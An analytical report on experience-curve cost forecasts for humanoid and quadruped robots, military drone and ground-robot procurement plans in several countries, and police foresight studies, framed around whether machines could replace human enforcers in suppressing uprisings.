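In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that the cost of building a plane falls steadily as a factory makes more of them. Economists now apply his rule to many products. Each time cumulative output (every unit ever made) doubles, unit cost falls by the same percentage, called the learning rate:

unit cost = first cost × (cumulative output ÷ initial output)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − learning rate)

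If a robot costs $100,000 and cumulative output then rises a hundredfold (about 6.6 doublings), a learning rate of 20% (b = 0.32) would cut its cost to about $23,000. A rate of 5% would cut it to about $71,000, and a rate of 40% to about $3,400.

Todd uses a learning rate of 20%, the rate for solar power, and gives 5% to 40% as the range in other industries. After a hundredfold expansion, costs at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 21, and the gap widens with every doubling. Goldman Sachs estimated in February 2024 that a humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, a fivefold range, so the learning rate is a larger source of uncertainty than the starting cost.

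Given the production trends that Denain and Rivière report, a 20% learning rate (a 20% fall in cost each time cumulative output doubles) would cut the cost of humanoids by 36% a year, quadrupeds by 23% and drones by 8%. Drone costs would fall most slowly because factories already make millions of drones, so their cumulative output takes longer to double.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) write in *The Industrial Explosion* that there is no trustworthy data for an experience curve for robots. They cite an investment firm's estimate that robot costs halve with each doubling of cumulative production, but the firm did not publish its raw data. Forecasters therefore have to borrow rates from other products. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated curves for 51 products. The table converts some of their results into learning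 rates and applies each to the $100,000 robot.

| Product | Learning rate | Robot's cost after a hundredfold rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 5% | $72,000 |
| Laser diodes | 17% | $29,000 |
| Black-and-white televisions | 23% | $18,000 |
| Solar panels | 23% | $17,000 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 38% | $4,400 |
| Hard disks | 47% | $1,500 |

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to choose a rate for a new product. Experts judge how complex its design is and how much each unit must be customised, and researchers then look up the rates of similar products. In tests on solar and wind power, the method's cost ranges overlapped well with actual costs. A humanoid has heavy moving parts, like a wind turbine, but factories can make identical copies, as they do with televisions. By the paper's criteria it is complex but needs little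 customisation, so a rate near the middle of the range is a reasonable guess.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a 100,000-fold increase in humanoid robot production would reduce costs by 97.5% at solar's learning rate. At a learning rate of 5%, the same increase would reduce costs by 57%.

### What robot prices have done so far

The most quoted figure comes from Unitree, whose average humanoid price fell from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan ($23,200) in 2025, according to Humanoid.guide's *China humanoid prices plunge as Unitree cites 72% drop*.

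Most of that fall comes from a change of product. Gasgoo reports that Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023, all full-size H1s. In 2024 it introduced the G1, which is about 130 cm tall and now starts at 85,000 yuan. The average would have dropped sharply even if neither model had become cheaper to make.

Prices within a single product line have fallen more slowly. Unitree cut the starting price of its small R1 by 25%, from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan, as Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports. The average price of Leju Robotics' Kuavo series fell by almost 26% in 2025, to 308,100 yuan (roughly $43,000), according to Invest in China's *Humanoid robots enter mass market*.

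The learning rate these prices imply depends on whether it is measured against Unitree's output or the world's. Unitree's cumulative sales doubled about ten times between 2023 and 2025, so its 72% price drop implies a rate of 12% per doubling. World output doubled about four times in that period, which implies 27%. If prices for comparable robots fall 25% a year while world output doubles every six months, the rate is about 13%. At that rate, the $100,000 robot would still cost about $38,000 after world output had grown a hundredfold.

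Quadrupeds have been on the market longer. Denain and Rivière found that entry-level models cost about $1,600 in April 2026, and that Chinese makers had undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. Unitree's average price has fallen much less, from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to about 27,000 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, as implied by the company's revenue and sales figures for those months. Its cumulative sales rose at least tenfold during that 30% drop, which gives a learning rate of around 10%. Here too, a shift in sales between cheap and expensive models could hide the true rate.

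Prices can also fall without any change in manufacturing cost. Unitree's gross margin on humanoids was 62.9% in the first three quarters of 2025, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?*, so its average humanoid cost only about $8,600 to make. Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcadian* that a university team built a one-metre humanoid with 3D-printed parts for about $6,800, which makes the $8,600 figure believable. Competition could therefore halve prices even if manufacturing did not improve, and a large buyer such as a government could also negotiate a lower price.

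Batteries and cameras are already so common that robots have little effect on their cost. Denain and Rivière calculate that a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras. Demand from phones and cars may keep making these parts cheaper, but only parts made mainly for robots, such as joints and hands, would get cheaper quickly as more robots are built. If half the cost of the $100,000 robot stayed flat and the other half fell 20% with each doubling of production, a hundredfold expansion would bring the price down to $61,000, not $23,000.

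### How well experience curves forecast

Researchers test these curves by hindcasting: they fit them to old data and check the predictions against what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. The paper's forecast for solar electricity, based on data up to 2009, had an expected error of about a factor of two for 2020 and five for 2030.

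Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for the size of such errors. If output grows steadily, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is roughly:

variance ≈ 1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly cost changes on record, and σ measures how much costs typically stray from the trend in a year. The first term grows because shocks add up over time, even when the trend is known exactly, as *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) explains. The second term is large when a short record makes the trend hard to estimate.

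The cost record for humanoid robots is very short. Suppose their costs are as volatile as solar's (σ = 0.145), forecasters have five years of data, and the hundredfold expansion takes ten years. The 95% range around the central forecast of $23,000 is then about a factor of six either way, or roughly $4,000 to $140,000. With 40 years of data, it would narrow to about $7,000 to $75,000. Both ranges are for a forecaster who already knows how many robots the world will build.

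Recent cost forecasts have mostly been too cautious. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the costs of five out of six energy technologies had fallen further by 2019 than the central forecasts from either experts or models. The underlying study, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, suggests that widespread policy support and market changes were the likely reason. Goldman Sachs also underestimated the fall in humanoid robots' manufacturing costs, expecting a drop of 15% to 20% in a year when they fell by 40%.

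However, the evidence over-represents technologies that became cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data come from curves that researchers had already chosen to publish. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) note in *The structure of technological learning* that nuclear reactors became more expensive as the world built more of them.

It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from producing more, since falling prices also lead people to buy more. The Second World War offers a better test, because armies ordered weapons according to need rather than price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found that the labour needed to build American planes, ships and vehicles fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. But the full unit cost of 523 military products fell by only about 7% per doubling, and roughly half of the total decline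 came with time, whatever the level of output. A crash programme to build police robots would therefore probably make them cheaper, but by less than the solar comparison suggests.

### Why a police robot would cost more

The cheapest humanoids are poor substitutes for an officer. *Humanoid Robot Price Break* lists the G1's weight as 35 kg and its maximum load as just over 2 kg. Its battery lasts two hours and costs $750, so the six needed for a 12-hour shift without recharging would cost $4,500, slightly more than an R1.

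Humanoid.guide found that prices fell most for robots used in shows and rentals, not factories. One type that rented for 25,000 yuan a day in early 2025 later rented for 2,199 yuan, which looks more like the result of a glut of performing robots than of a breakthrough in manufacturing. Some working models are getting cheaper too. Invest in China reports that Astribot sells an industrial humanoid from 89,900 yuan, and TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports a similar figure from another manufacturer. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and neither includes protection against a crowd. Robotics and Automation News puts advanced industrial systems at more than $250,000.

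A hardened or armed version would need stronger joints, a protective shell, secure communications and perhaps a weapon mount. These parts might also get cheaper more slowly, because they would benefit only from police and military orders, while the rest of the robot, if built on a civilian body, would benefit from millions of civilian sales. Atouife and Jenkins studied equipment that makes hydrogen and showed that cost forecasts change greatly depending on whether variants of a technology share one learning curve or each follow their own.

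The same reasoning applies to countries. If China has made 97% of all humanoids, manufacturers elsewhere are about five doublings of cumulative production behind. At a 20% learning rate, their robots would cost about three times as much. Actual prices are consistent with such a gap. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* compares the G1, which starts at about $12,000, with foreign equivalents at $30,000 to more than $130,000. A state cut off from Chinese robots or parts could therefore lose years of price declines at once.

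Some of the knowledge would still spread. According to Atouife and Jenkins, joint ventures, equipment suppliers and workers who changed employers all helped solar manufacturers learn from one another. Builders can also design robots that don't need scarce parts. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) presents a humanoid made from 3D-printed parts and components that are easy to buy in several countries, though a research robot of this kind could not withstand a riot.

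### Operators, maintenance and software

Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years and that annual maintenance costs a third of the purchase price. A $25,000 robot on duty half the time would then cost $1.90 per hour to buy and another $1.90 to maintain. Electricity adds about three cents. Todd estimates that running the AI could initially cost $10 an hour, based on the price of o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model. In that case, the purchase price would be about a seventh of the total hourly cost.

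Todd expects the cost of a given level of AI to fall threefold a year, so AI use that costs $10 now would cost about four cents in five years. A police force might spend some of that saving on better models. Remote operators would not get cheaper in the same way, because wages tend to rise over time. Their cost per robot falls only if each operator can supervise more machines.

Software development is another cost that does not fall as hardware gets cheaper. Unitree's research and development spending rose 250% in the third quarter of 2026 as it worked on AI for its robots, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). If teaching robots to restrain people safely cost $1 billion (a guess for illustration), it would add $1,000 per robot for a fleet of a million and $100,000 per robot for a fleet of 10,000, so a small state would have to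 buy software that someone else had developed.

### When cost stops being the obstacle

One test of affordability is whether a fleet costs no more each year than the people it replaces. The next table applies this test to the fleets needed to handle an uprising, which range from 0.625 to 2 machines per enforcer replaced. It uses Todd's assumptions about lifetime and maintenance, one operator for every ten machines, and $1,000 a year per machine for power and AI. The yearly costs per enforcer are illustrative round numbers.

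| State | Yearly cost of one enforcer | Highest affordable price per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | $80,000 | $46,000–$180,000 |
| Middle-income | $20,000 | $10,000–$44,000 |
| Poor | $5,000 | $1,500–$10,000 |

A rich state could therefore pay more than most commercial humanoids cost today. Its main obstacle is that no robot on sale can do the job. A poor state could afford only the smallest current models, and only on optimistic assumptions about how much work each machine does.

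How long that lasts depends mostly on the learning rate. If a suitable robot cost $25,000 at the end of 2026 and production then grew by about 70% a year, its price would reach $10,000 in about 2028 at a learning rate of 40% and in about 2031 at 20%. At 5%, the world would have to build about 19 billion robots before the price fell that far. If the robot started at $100,000, which is more realistic for a machine with strong, dexterous hands, its price would not reach $10,000 until about 2039 at a 20% rate.

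Rulers may not apply this test, however, because a government that expects its army to mutiny might pay several times an officer's wage for a machine that cannot refuse orders. It would also have to pay for the fleet up front and keep paying its officers while the fleet was being built. At $50,000 per robot, an uprising fleet would cost Singapore $0.3 billion to $1 billion and Iran $14 billion to $45 billion. If Iran needed machines for only three eighths of its capacity, as in the earlier example of a regime that loses 80% of its enforcers, the cost would fall to between $5 billion and $17 billion.

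## What armed forces plan to buy

Armies will probably own large numbers of robots before police forces do. They have more money, accept heavier losses of equipment, and have an urgent reason to keep people out of danger. Their published plans give quantities and dates, which makes the plans some of the best evidence of what states will buy over the next few years. Most of the machines are small single-use attack drones or vehicles that carry supplies, and so far they mostly add to what soldiers can do rather than replace them.

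### The American budget request

The United States has the largest plan. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying troops under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The new money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was created in 2025 to speed up drone purchases and received $225.9 million in 2026.

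Less than a third of the Pentagon's drone request is for buying uncrewed machines. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel. The military news site Task & Purpose reports that the total also covers training, operations and maintenance.

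Congress may not provide most of this money. The administration wants to fund much of its defence plan through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In June, senators who oversee spending already doubted that another such bill would pass (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). Their own draft budget is far smaller (Lawrence, November 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The two totals may not cover exactly the same programmes, but that would not explain such a wide gap.

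Reconciliation money also moves slowly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous round almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee has a reason to criticise one-off funding, because it wants a larger regular budget, but the delay still makes the date of a budget request a poor guide to when equipment will arrive.

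If reconciliation fails, the Pentagon could still buy more drones, probably by cutting "exquisite weapons and systems", according to its chief technology officer, Emil Michael (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The drones would then replace expensive jets and missiles, not soldiers. The Senate committee's bill sets aside $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, 33 times as much as for drones and counter-drone systems.

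### Drone orders and deliveries

The Pentagon is buying small drones mainly through the Drone Dominance Program. The program's goal is more than 200,000 drones by 2027, most of them cheap one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). In December 2025, the Army had announced a figure of about 340,000 drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each (cited in Oliverio).

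Companies compete for the orders in a series of trials called Gauntlets. After the first, early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted all the drones delivered within four and a half months. More than five months later, its public tracker listed 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered as delivered, though some of those were still awaiting inspection. Only three of the 11 companies had finished, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors from outside China, since American law bars the military from using Chinese ones. Ukraine and Russia make millions of similar drones a year with Chinese parts.

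The drones are improving quickly. In the first trial, only 24% managed to fly 10 km. In the second, a few months later, every drone that attempted the long-distance test reached 15 km. The Pentagon plans to order about 60,000 from the winners, and Harper expects the last two trials to follow at intervals of about six months. The final orders would therefore come in late 2027, leaving little time to deliver 200,000 drones by the end of that year.

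Headline figures for drone deliveries can mislead because they may include defences against drones. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 "unmanned systems and counter-drone capabilities" to its command for the Middle East, at a cost of about $782 million. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, and only about 1,400 were attack drones, boats or submarines.

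Armed forces plan to buy larger machines in much smaller numbers. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports that the US Air Force aims to have 500 uncrewed jets flying alongside its piloted fighters by that year. Ground robots, which matter most for internal security, get little money. According to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, the US committed just over $115 million to them in fiscal 2026, less than 1% of what the Pentagon had sought for autonomous systems that year. One contract pays nearly $25 million for "more than a dozen" vehicles, or up to $2 million each.

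### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new military headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the armed forces' scattered drone projects under one four-star commander. A memo of 30 November requires it to start operating by 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

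The date in the memo is for "initial operational capability", which means that a headquarters exists and can do some of its work, not that an autonomous force is ready to fight. The command could still speed up purchases, because one commander could argue for drones against officers who prefer ships and tanks.

Its early tasks also show that the Pentagon expects robots to need people. The memo set 4 December as the deadline for instructing the armed services on career fields for robotics. The Army already has a specialism for warrant officers who teach soldiers to use robots, according to Oliverio. Each service will also create its own part of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that an order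 of 1 October has already directed the Army to do so. The Pentagon is planning for a mixed force of people and robots. Its acting budget chief said in April that "manned-unmanned teaming is the future of combat."

### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine is buying far more ground robots than the United States. By July 2026 it had contracted more than 22,000 for the year, almost twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Delo.ua's *Закупівлі зросли майже вдвічі* (2026). Another Delo.ua report, on the industry, gives a target of 25,000 and lists tax, parts, staff and financing among the obstacles for manufacturers. Thousands of the robots had reached military units by late July, according to the government newspaper Uriadovyi Kurier.

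Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that robots were replacing people where possible in the most dangerous supply and rescue jobs. He put the June total at more than 16,600 missions, 18.6% more than in May, according to InternetUA's *16 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that the total passed 25,000 in August. This is the clearest case of machines taking over soldiers' work, but each robot seems to do little of it. If 10,000 robots were in service in August (a guess), they averaged two or three missions each that month. Many robots probably sit idle or under repair most of the time, or have already been destroyed, so a police planner should not assume that every robot a force owns is available for use on the street.

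Ukraine's government is also changing how it buys ground robots. In August it opened its first tender in which the defence ministry sets the specifications, and no manufacturer can win more than half of the orders in any class of robot (Mukhina 2026, *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*). Common specifications should make repairs and mass production easier. Splitting the orders also keeps one company from controlling the fleet, and a ruler worried about sabotage or a coup would want the same safeguard.

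Fedorov, since dismissed as minister, has a more ambitious plan called the Army of Robots. It calls for tens of thousands of roughly human-shaped machines, at $10,000 to $20,000 each, to carry supplies, clear mines and hold positions (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*). The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* adds that he wants a humanoid to kill a Russian soldier within six months, or by about spring 2027. The price matters more than one such killing, which would prove little about reliability. At Fedorov's target price, which is not a manufacturer's quote, a fleet of 30,000 would cost $300 million to $600 million. A middle-income state could afford that for police robots if they could do an officer's work.

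Aerial drones still make up most of Ukraine's uncrewed force. The country made nearly five million in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, and РБК-Україна's *Тактичні ракети, літаки та 5 000 пікапів* reports that the state procurement agency's drone contracts grew by 300% in 2026.

### Russia, China, South Korea and Europe

Russia made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military in November 2025. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has said that Russia wants the branch to have about 165,000 people in 2026 and 210,000 by 2030. His estimate deserves some caution because he is fighting Russia, but if it is roughly right, the branch will have more people than the whole British Army. Russia still has a strong reason to use machines, because it has suffered about 1.4 million dead and wounded, according to an analysis by Andreas Urbanski that Vision of Humanity summarises.

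China publishes no target for military robots, so any date for its plans is guesswork. Urbanski points out that the Chinese workforce may shrink by at least a quarter by 2050 and that the country trains robots for combat in dedicated centres. In 2024 it displayed a robot dog carrying a machine gun. China's advantage is that its factories can fill an order for machines faster than any other country's. But its armed forces have not fought a war since 1979 and have much less experience using drones than Ukraine's or Russia's.

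South Korea is the best place to look for machines replacing soldiers, because it has fewer and fewer young men. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in 2025. Yet its best-known drone plan, which the defence ministry announced that September, is to train 500,000 soldiers to fly drones, starting with about 11,000 training drones in 2026. The drones are meant to make a smaller army stronger, and nearly every soldier would become an operator.

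Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review came closest to setting a target for how much of an army should be machines. It proposed that crewed vehicles and aircraft make up 20% of the army's fighting equipment, reusable drones 40%, and single-use weapons such as shells, missiles and attack drones the other 40%. These percentages cover only equipment, and the same review recommended slightly more full-time soldiers when money allows. Germany also wants more soldiers but is struggling to find enough volunteers to reach its NATO target of 260,000.

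The table compares the plans that give firm numbers.

| Buyer and machine | Quantity and date | Money | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, small attack drones | More than 200,000 by 2027 | About $1 billion | 13,440 by August 2026 |
| United States, uncrewed jets | 500 by 2032 | Part of the 2027 request | Test aircraft |
| Ukraine, ground robots | 22,000 to 25,000 in 2026 | Not published | Thousands by July 2026 |
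| Fedorov's Army of Robots | Tens of thousands, no date | $10,000–$20,000 each | None yet |

### How many people the machines need

Uncrewed systems can still need many people. In the early 2010s, the US Air Force needed more than 150 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who watched the video. A crew flying small attack drones in Ukraine usually has two to four members. Ukrainian ground robots often need a driver too, who controls them remotely, away from the front.

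Better software could sharply reduce these numbers. One person controlled 200 drones in the demonstration, and at that rate 1,000 operators could fly 200,000 at once. But a demonstration does not include a week of bad weather or the work of charging, repairing and transporting the drones, which is harder to automate than flying them.

The number of single-use drones is almost no guide to how much labour they replace, because they are closer to ammunition than to robot soldiers. If a crew of three launched ten drones a day, it would use 3,650 in a year, so 55 such crews, or 165 people, would use about 200,000.

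Staffing also determines whether the machines reduce a ruler's dependence on enforcers. A fleet of 20,000 ground robots with one operator and half a mechanic each would need 30,000 people, any of whom could refuse. With one operator for every 20 robots and one mechanic for every ten, it would need 3,000. The smaller force would be much easier to select for loyalty and to watch. Of the plans described here, the American ones emphasize autonomy most and therefore come closest to the lower staffing ratio, though they include very few ground robots.

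### General Milley's forecast

The most quoted forecast of a robotic army comes from Mark Milley, who was the highest-ranking US military officer, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, until 2023. According to The National Interest's *Here Comes Terminator*, Milley said at a 2024 event that "a third, maybe 25% to a third" of the US military would be robotic in 10 to 15 years, or between 2034 and 2039. He called this "my guess". The article's headline simplified this to one third by 2039.

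Milley did not say what the third is a share of, and the answer changes everything:

- By number, it is easy to reach. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, so 650,000 machines would make up a third of the combined total. The Army's plan for 340,000 small drones would be more than halfway there, and Hegseth expects millions in the years to come.
- By money, it is a long way off. Even if Congress approved everything, drones and counter-drone weapons would account for about 5% of the $1.5 trillion defence request for 2027.
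- By jobs, there is no sign of it yet. The Pentagon is creating new careers in robotics, and none of its drone plans sets a target for cutting troops.

Milley was probably thinking of something between these, such as the share of aircraft, ships and vehicles that have no crew. That could plausibly reach a third by the late 2030s, since the Air Force alone wants 500 uncrewed jets by 2032. His experience makes him a good judge of what generals want, but less so of how fast engineers can build it.

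Even if a third of the military's force became robotic, that would not be enough to put down an uprising. In the earlier example of a regime that needs half its capacity and loses 80% of its enforcers, machines must supply 37.5% of total capacity. A third is slightly less than that, and only machines that work without a willing operator count towards the 37.5%. The forecast also concerns an army built to fight other armies, and most of its machines would be of little use against a crowd.

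### From the battlefield to the street

Only some military spending on robots would help an interior ministry acquire police robots. Urbanski notes that armed quadrupeds, aircraft and boats use the same kinds of batteries, sensors and motors as other robots. Large military orders should therefore make these parts cheaper and more plentiful. Such orders would do much less to increase the supply of precision gears, the likely bottleneck for humanoids, because small drones do not need them. A war could even delay police robots, since the army would compete for the same motors and the magnets inside them. China supplies 90% to 98% of these magnets.

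Navigation software should carry over well to internal security, since a robot that can cross a ruined village without GPS can probably find its way through a city. Jamming also gives armies a strong reason to build machines that keep working when they lose contact with their operators, and the American company Overland AI sells its ground vehicles on that basis. A government facing protesters controls its own radio network, so it has less technical need for such machines. But it would want them for political reasons, because an operator who refuses orders cannot stop a robot that can work without one. Military spending may therefore fund the ability that matters most to the machine share, even though no army is buying it for that purpose.

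Armies also train people to run large fleets of machines, and some of those machines eventually become surplus. Since the 1990s, the Pentagon has passed unwanted equipment, including armoured vehicles and bomb-disposal robots, on to American police forces. Ukraine has ordered 22,000 ground robots, more than the highest estimate of what Singapore would need in an uprising, but most of them are carriers. A robot that can haul 300 kg could bring barriers and tear gas to a police line, but officers would still have to hold that line.

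The biggest obstacle to using military strike drones for internal security is that they can do little police work except kill. For some rulers, that would be enough to make them useful almost immediately. Iran's government needed about 50,000 people to crush the uprising of January 2026. A few thousand operators with attack drones could not have done all of that work, but they might have done much of the killing, from a distance and under guard. This is the quickest way to turn current purchases to internal security, and it could happen before 2030. A brutal government would then need fewer enforcers, but it would still be far from able to do without them.

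Military and police rules on the use of force also differ. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters on sight, while police in most countries may shoot only to stop a serious threat to life. A dictator can abolish the police rule quickly, but software that can tell an armed attacker from a frightened bystander takes much longer to develop, and armies have little reason to perfect it for use on crowds.

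Police usually answer to an interior ministry with its own budget, suppliers and priorities. That ministry also has less reason than the armed forces to buy robots. Fedorov justified ground robots by the soldiers' lives they save, but riot police rarely die at work, so their ministry would have to justify robots by lower costs or greater obedience. These differences would normally add years to the gap between military and police use.

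That delay may be shortest where it matters most, in states where a robot bought for the armed forces already belongs to an organisation that puts down uprisings. China's People's Armed Police is under military command, Iran's Revolutionary Guards fight both foreign enemies and protesters, and Bangladesh's government called in the army when the police could not cope. In the United States, by contrast, the law generally keeps the regular army out of police work, with exceptions such as an insurrection.

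### Rules on human control

International rules are unlikely to delay these plans before 2030. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both voted against a United Nations resolution on such weapons in November 2025, as did Israel. China abstained, and 156 countries voted in favor.

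An earlier ban from the same forum, on lasers designed to blind people, took effect almost three years after governments adopted it. If the experts finish in late 2028 and governments adopt a binding text at once, a similar delay would bring it into force in 2031. The states with the largest drone programmes might not join.

National rules do little to limit these plans either. The Pentagon's 2023 directive allows officials to approve a weapon that selects its own targets. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review of some autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. This is looser than the policy The National Interest describes, which would require a human operator to control lethal weapons.

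For internal security, the greater weakness of the Geneva talks is their scope. They take place under a convention on conventional weapons that covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless negotiators change that, even a binding agreement would not restrict the use of autonomous weapons against protesters, leaving only human rights law and the country's own courts to restrain the government.

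## What police forces expect

Police forces publish less than armies about the machines they intend to buy, and most of what they publish describes robots that help officers with dangerous or repetitive work. Dubai set a much bolder target in 2017, but its physical robots have not come close to meeting it.

Much of this material comes from foresight studies, which describe several plausible futures so that an organisation can prepare for them. A forecast instead estimates how likely an event is by a certain date, such as "There is a 20% chance that robots will do most of Singapore's street patrols by 2035", and anyone can later compare it with what happened. A foresight study that describes a robot patrol in 2035 isn't wrong if no such patrol exists that year, because its writers never claimed that it would.

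### Europol's scenarios for 2035

On 8 December 2025 the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a 48-page foresight study of drones and robots. It combines a review of current machines and rules with fictional scenes set in 2035. *EU police warn of looming 'Robocop-style dystopia' within decade* (Stevens, 2025) quotes at length a scene in which robots deliver parcels and clean the streets, while resentful people vandalise them or set them on fire. Police carry "RoboFreezer" guns and throw grenades that release nets to catch drones. *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* (Hart) describes other scenes in which criminals hijack care robots to spy on families or groom children.

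Most of these robots belong to civilians or criminals, and the police have to deal with them. Europol does not expect robots to replace officers entirely. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that Europol calls cooperation between humans and robots "critical", particularly in rescues, investigations and evidence collection. But Europol also thinks routine work such as patrols and traffic management could become automated, and that this might cause resentment inside the security services. Resentful officers could delay purchases, or become less willing to defend the government that bought the robots.

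Europol is cautious about what current machines can do. Police already use them to watch suspects, map crime scenes, find missing people and dispose of bombs. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) lists their main limits as low autonomy, short battery life, specialisation in a single task and dependence on industrial suppliers. Bomb disposal robots have done useful work for decades, so heise online's *Drones and robots in crime fighting* goes too far in concluding that these limits prevent police from using such machines effectively. But the limits would matter a great deal to a state that wanted robots to do most of its policing.

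Specialisation makes a fleet larger. If a city needs 1,000 machines to patrol by day and 1,000 to guard buildings at night, then ignoring charging time, it needs only 1,000 machines if each can do both jobs, but 2,000 if each can do only one.

The limits on autonomy are partly legal. Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats* reports that European drone rules mainly cover aircraft that a person pilots remotely, and that Europol found no clear guidelines for autonomous operation, including fail-safes and human oversight. Until such guidelines exist, European police will probably buy mostly machines that need an operator, who can refuse orders.

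Europol is concerned that most suppliers of drones and robots are in the United States and Asia. In a passage quoted in the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*, it warns that "without European alternatives" police risk dependency on foreign suppliers and weak cybersecurity and data protection. A foreign supplier that disapproved of a crackdown could also withhold software updates.

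Europol finds "a critical gap" in equipment made for law enforcement, because developers concentrate on civilian or military customers. For example, an army can usually destroy a hostile drone, but police have to protect bystanders and want the drone intact as evidence. A robot for crowd control would also have to limit its use of force, which is another reason why large military orders may not produce useful police robots.

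Unmanned Airspace lists nine recommendations from the study, including a site for testing machines in realistic conditions, EU-wide standards, central purchasing, public consultation and extensive training of personnel. None sets a number of robots or a year by which police should have them. The recommendation on training suggests that Europol expects police forces to keep employing people. Van der Hoeven says in *Europol Warns* that Europol also regards meaningful human oversight as essential to public trust.

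Denis Niezgoda, chief commercial officer of the warehouse robot company Locus Robotics, told The Telegraph that technical and regulatory barriers would prevent the more extreme scenarios in Europol's study by 2035. "I don't see Robocop crossing our streets and policing," he said, and he did not believe robots would "erase work". Niezgoda knows the technology, but he also sells robots to companies whose workers worry about their jobs. His reply also partly misses the point of the study, since Europol was not predicting robot police. A Europol spokesperson said the aim was to "anticipate plausible future scenarios" that could inform decisions today.

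Two academics who spoke to Hart raised better objections. Giovanni Luca Masala, a roboticist at the University of Kent, said adoption depends on the market, cost and mass production as well as technology. Martim Brandão of King's College London said he knew of no evidence for some of the scenarios, such as violent reactions to automation. He also criticised Europol for discussing criminals who hack home robots but not police who might do the same. He said he worried more about police and intelligence agencies than about terrorists, "especially given the ongoing authoritarian shifts across the world".

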